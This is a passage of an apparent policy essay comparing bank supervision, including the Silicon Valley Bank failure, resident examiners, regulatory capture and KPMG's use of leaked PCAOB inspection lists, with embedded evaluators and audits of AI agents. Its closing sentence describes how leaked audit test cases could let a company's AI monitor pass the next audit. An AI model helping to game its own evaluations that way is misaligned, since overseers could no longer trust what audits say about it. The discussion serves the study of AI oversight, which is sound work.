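Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next morning. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank at the time, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

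In November 2021, supervisors issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, and a year later they issued one about its interest-rate modelling. Also in 2022, they rated its governance and controls deficient and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix problems. They hadn't delivered it when the bank failed, and the public wouldn't normally have seen it anyway.

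Investors could see some of the bank's risks. Its accounts for 2022 showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. They also showed that most of its deposits were uninsured. Outsiders couldn't know that supervisors considered the bank's managers poor at handling these risks, or how long the warnings had gone unresolved.

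Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve published the review and more than two dozen supervisory documents. Barr concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. So the examiners had the access they needed but acted too slowly, and secrecy kept anyone else from questioning the delay.

It is hard to say whether publishing the findings would have helped. Publishing them in early 2023 might only have started the run sooner. Under a deadline like the PCAOB's, any 2021 findings the bank hadn't fixed would have become public by November 2022, which might also have frightened depositors. However, the bank's managers would have known about that deadline for a year, and for most of that year they still had time to raise capital or reduce risk.

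Fear of bank runs is the best reason to keep supervisors' findings secret, and it applies only weakly to AI agents. Each depositor who leaves a weak bank makes it weaker for those who stay, whereas a shop that reads a bad report about its refund agent can switch it off without harming other shops. Publishing a fault could cause a similar rush among fraudsters to exploit it, but delaying publication briefly to allow repairs would remove most of that risk.

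### Resident examiners and embedded evaluators

AI companies' embedded evaluators resemble the examiners who follow a large bank all year, but have much less power.

| | Examiner at a large bank | Embedded evaluator at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | An agreement that the company can decline to renew |
| Pay | A salary from the supervisor; the OCC funds itself mainly through fees on banks | Varies: Anthropic pays Faculty, while METR has taken free model credits but no fee |
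| Length of stay | Often years; the OCC normally rotates the lead examiner after five | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Response to a serious fault | The agency can order changes and impose fines | The evaluator can report it |
| What the public sees | Formal orders, but not ordinary findings | Usually a report, often with redactions |

Bank examiners' pay is less like that of external safety auditors than it looks. Banks ultimately fund much of their own supervision, but a bank can't choose its examiner or withhold the examiner's salary after a bad report. Banks have sometimes been able to choose their supervisory agency, which gives them a weaker form of that influence. Before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its fees made up 12% to 15% of the revenue of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished.

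Long stays help examiners understand a bank, but they can also lead to capture, in which supervisors come to share the views of the people they supervise. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that her findings were the reason. A review it commissioned in 2009 had already found its supervisors too deferential to banks.

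An embedded evaluator who leaves after six weeks has less time both to become deferential and to learn where the problems are. The evaluator's organisation has a stronger reason than an examiner to be polite, because it needs the company to invite it back.

Supervisors may not use their legal powers, even when those powers are ample, as they were for Silicon Valley Bank's examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat urged regulators to drop new policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, and warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

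Job offers are a problem for both groups. Federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of leaving the agency if they were responsible for that bank for at least two months in their final year. OpenAI's embedding protocols also include cooling-off periods, but those come from the company's own arrangements, not from law.

From 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees who brought confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, or obtained them from a colleague still at the board. KPMG staff then reviewed and improved some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the firm paid a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct. Similarly, an evaluator who took the auditor's 500 test frauds to a job at the refund company could help the company's monitor pass the next audit.
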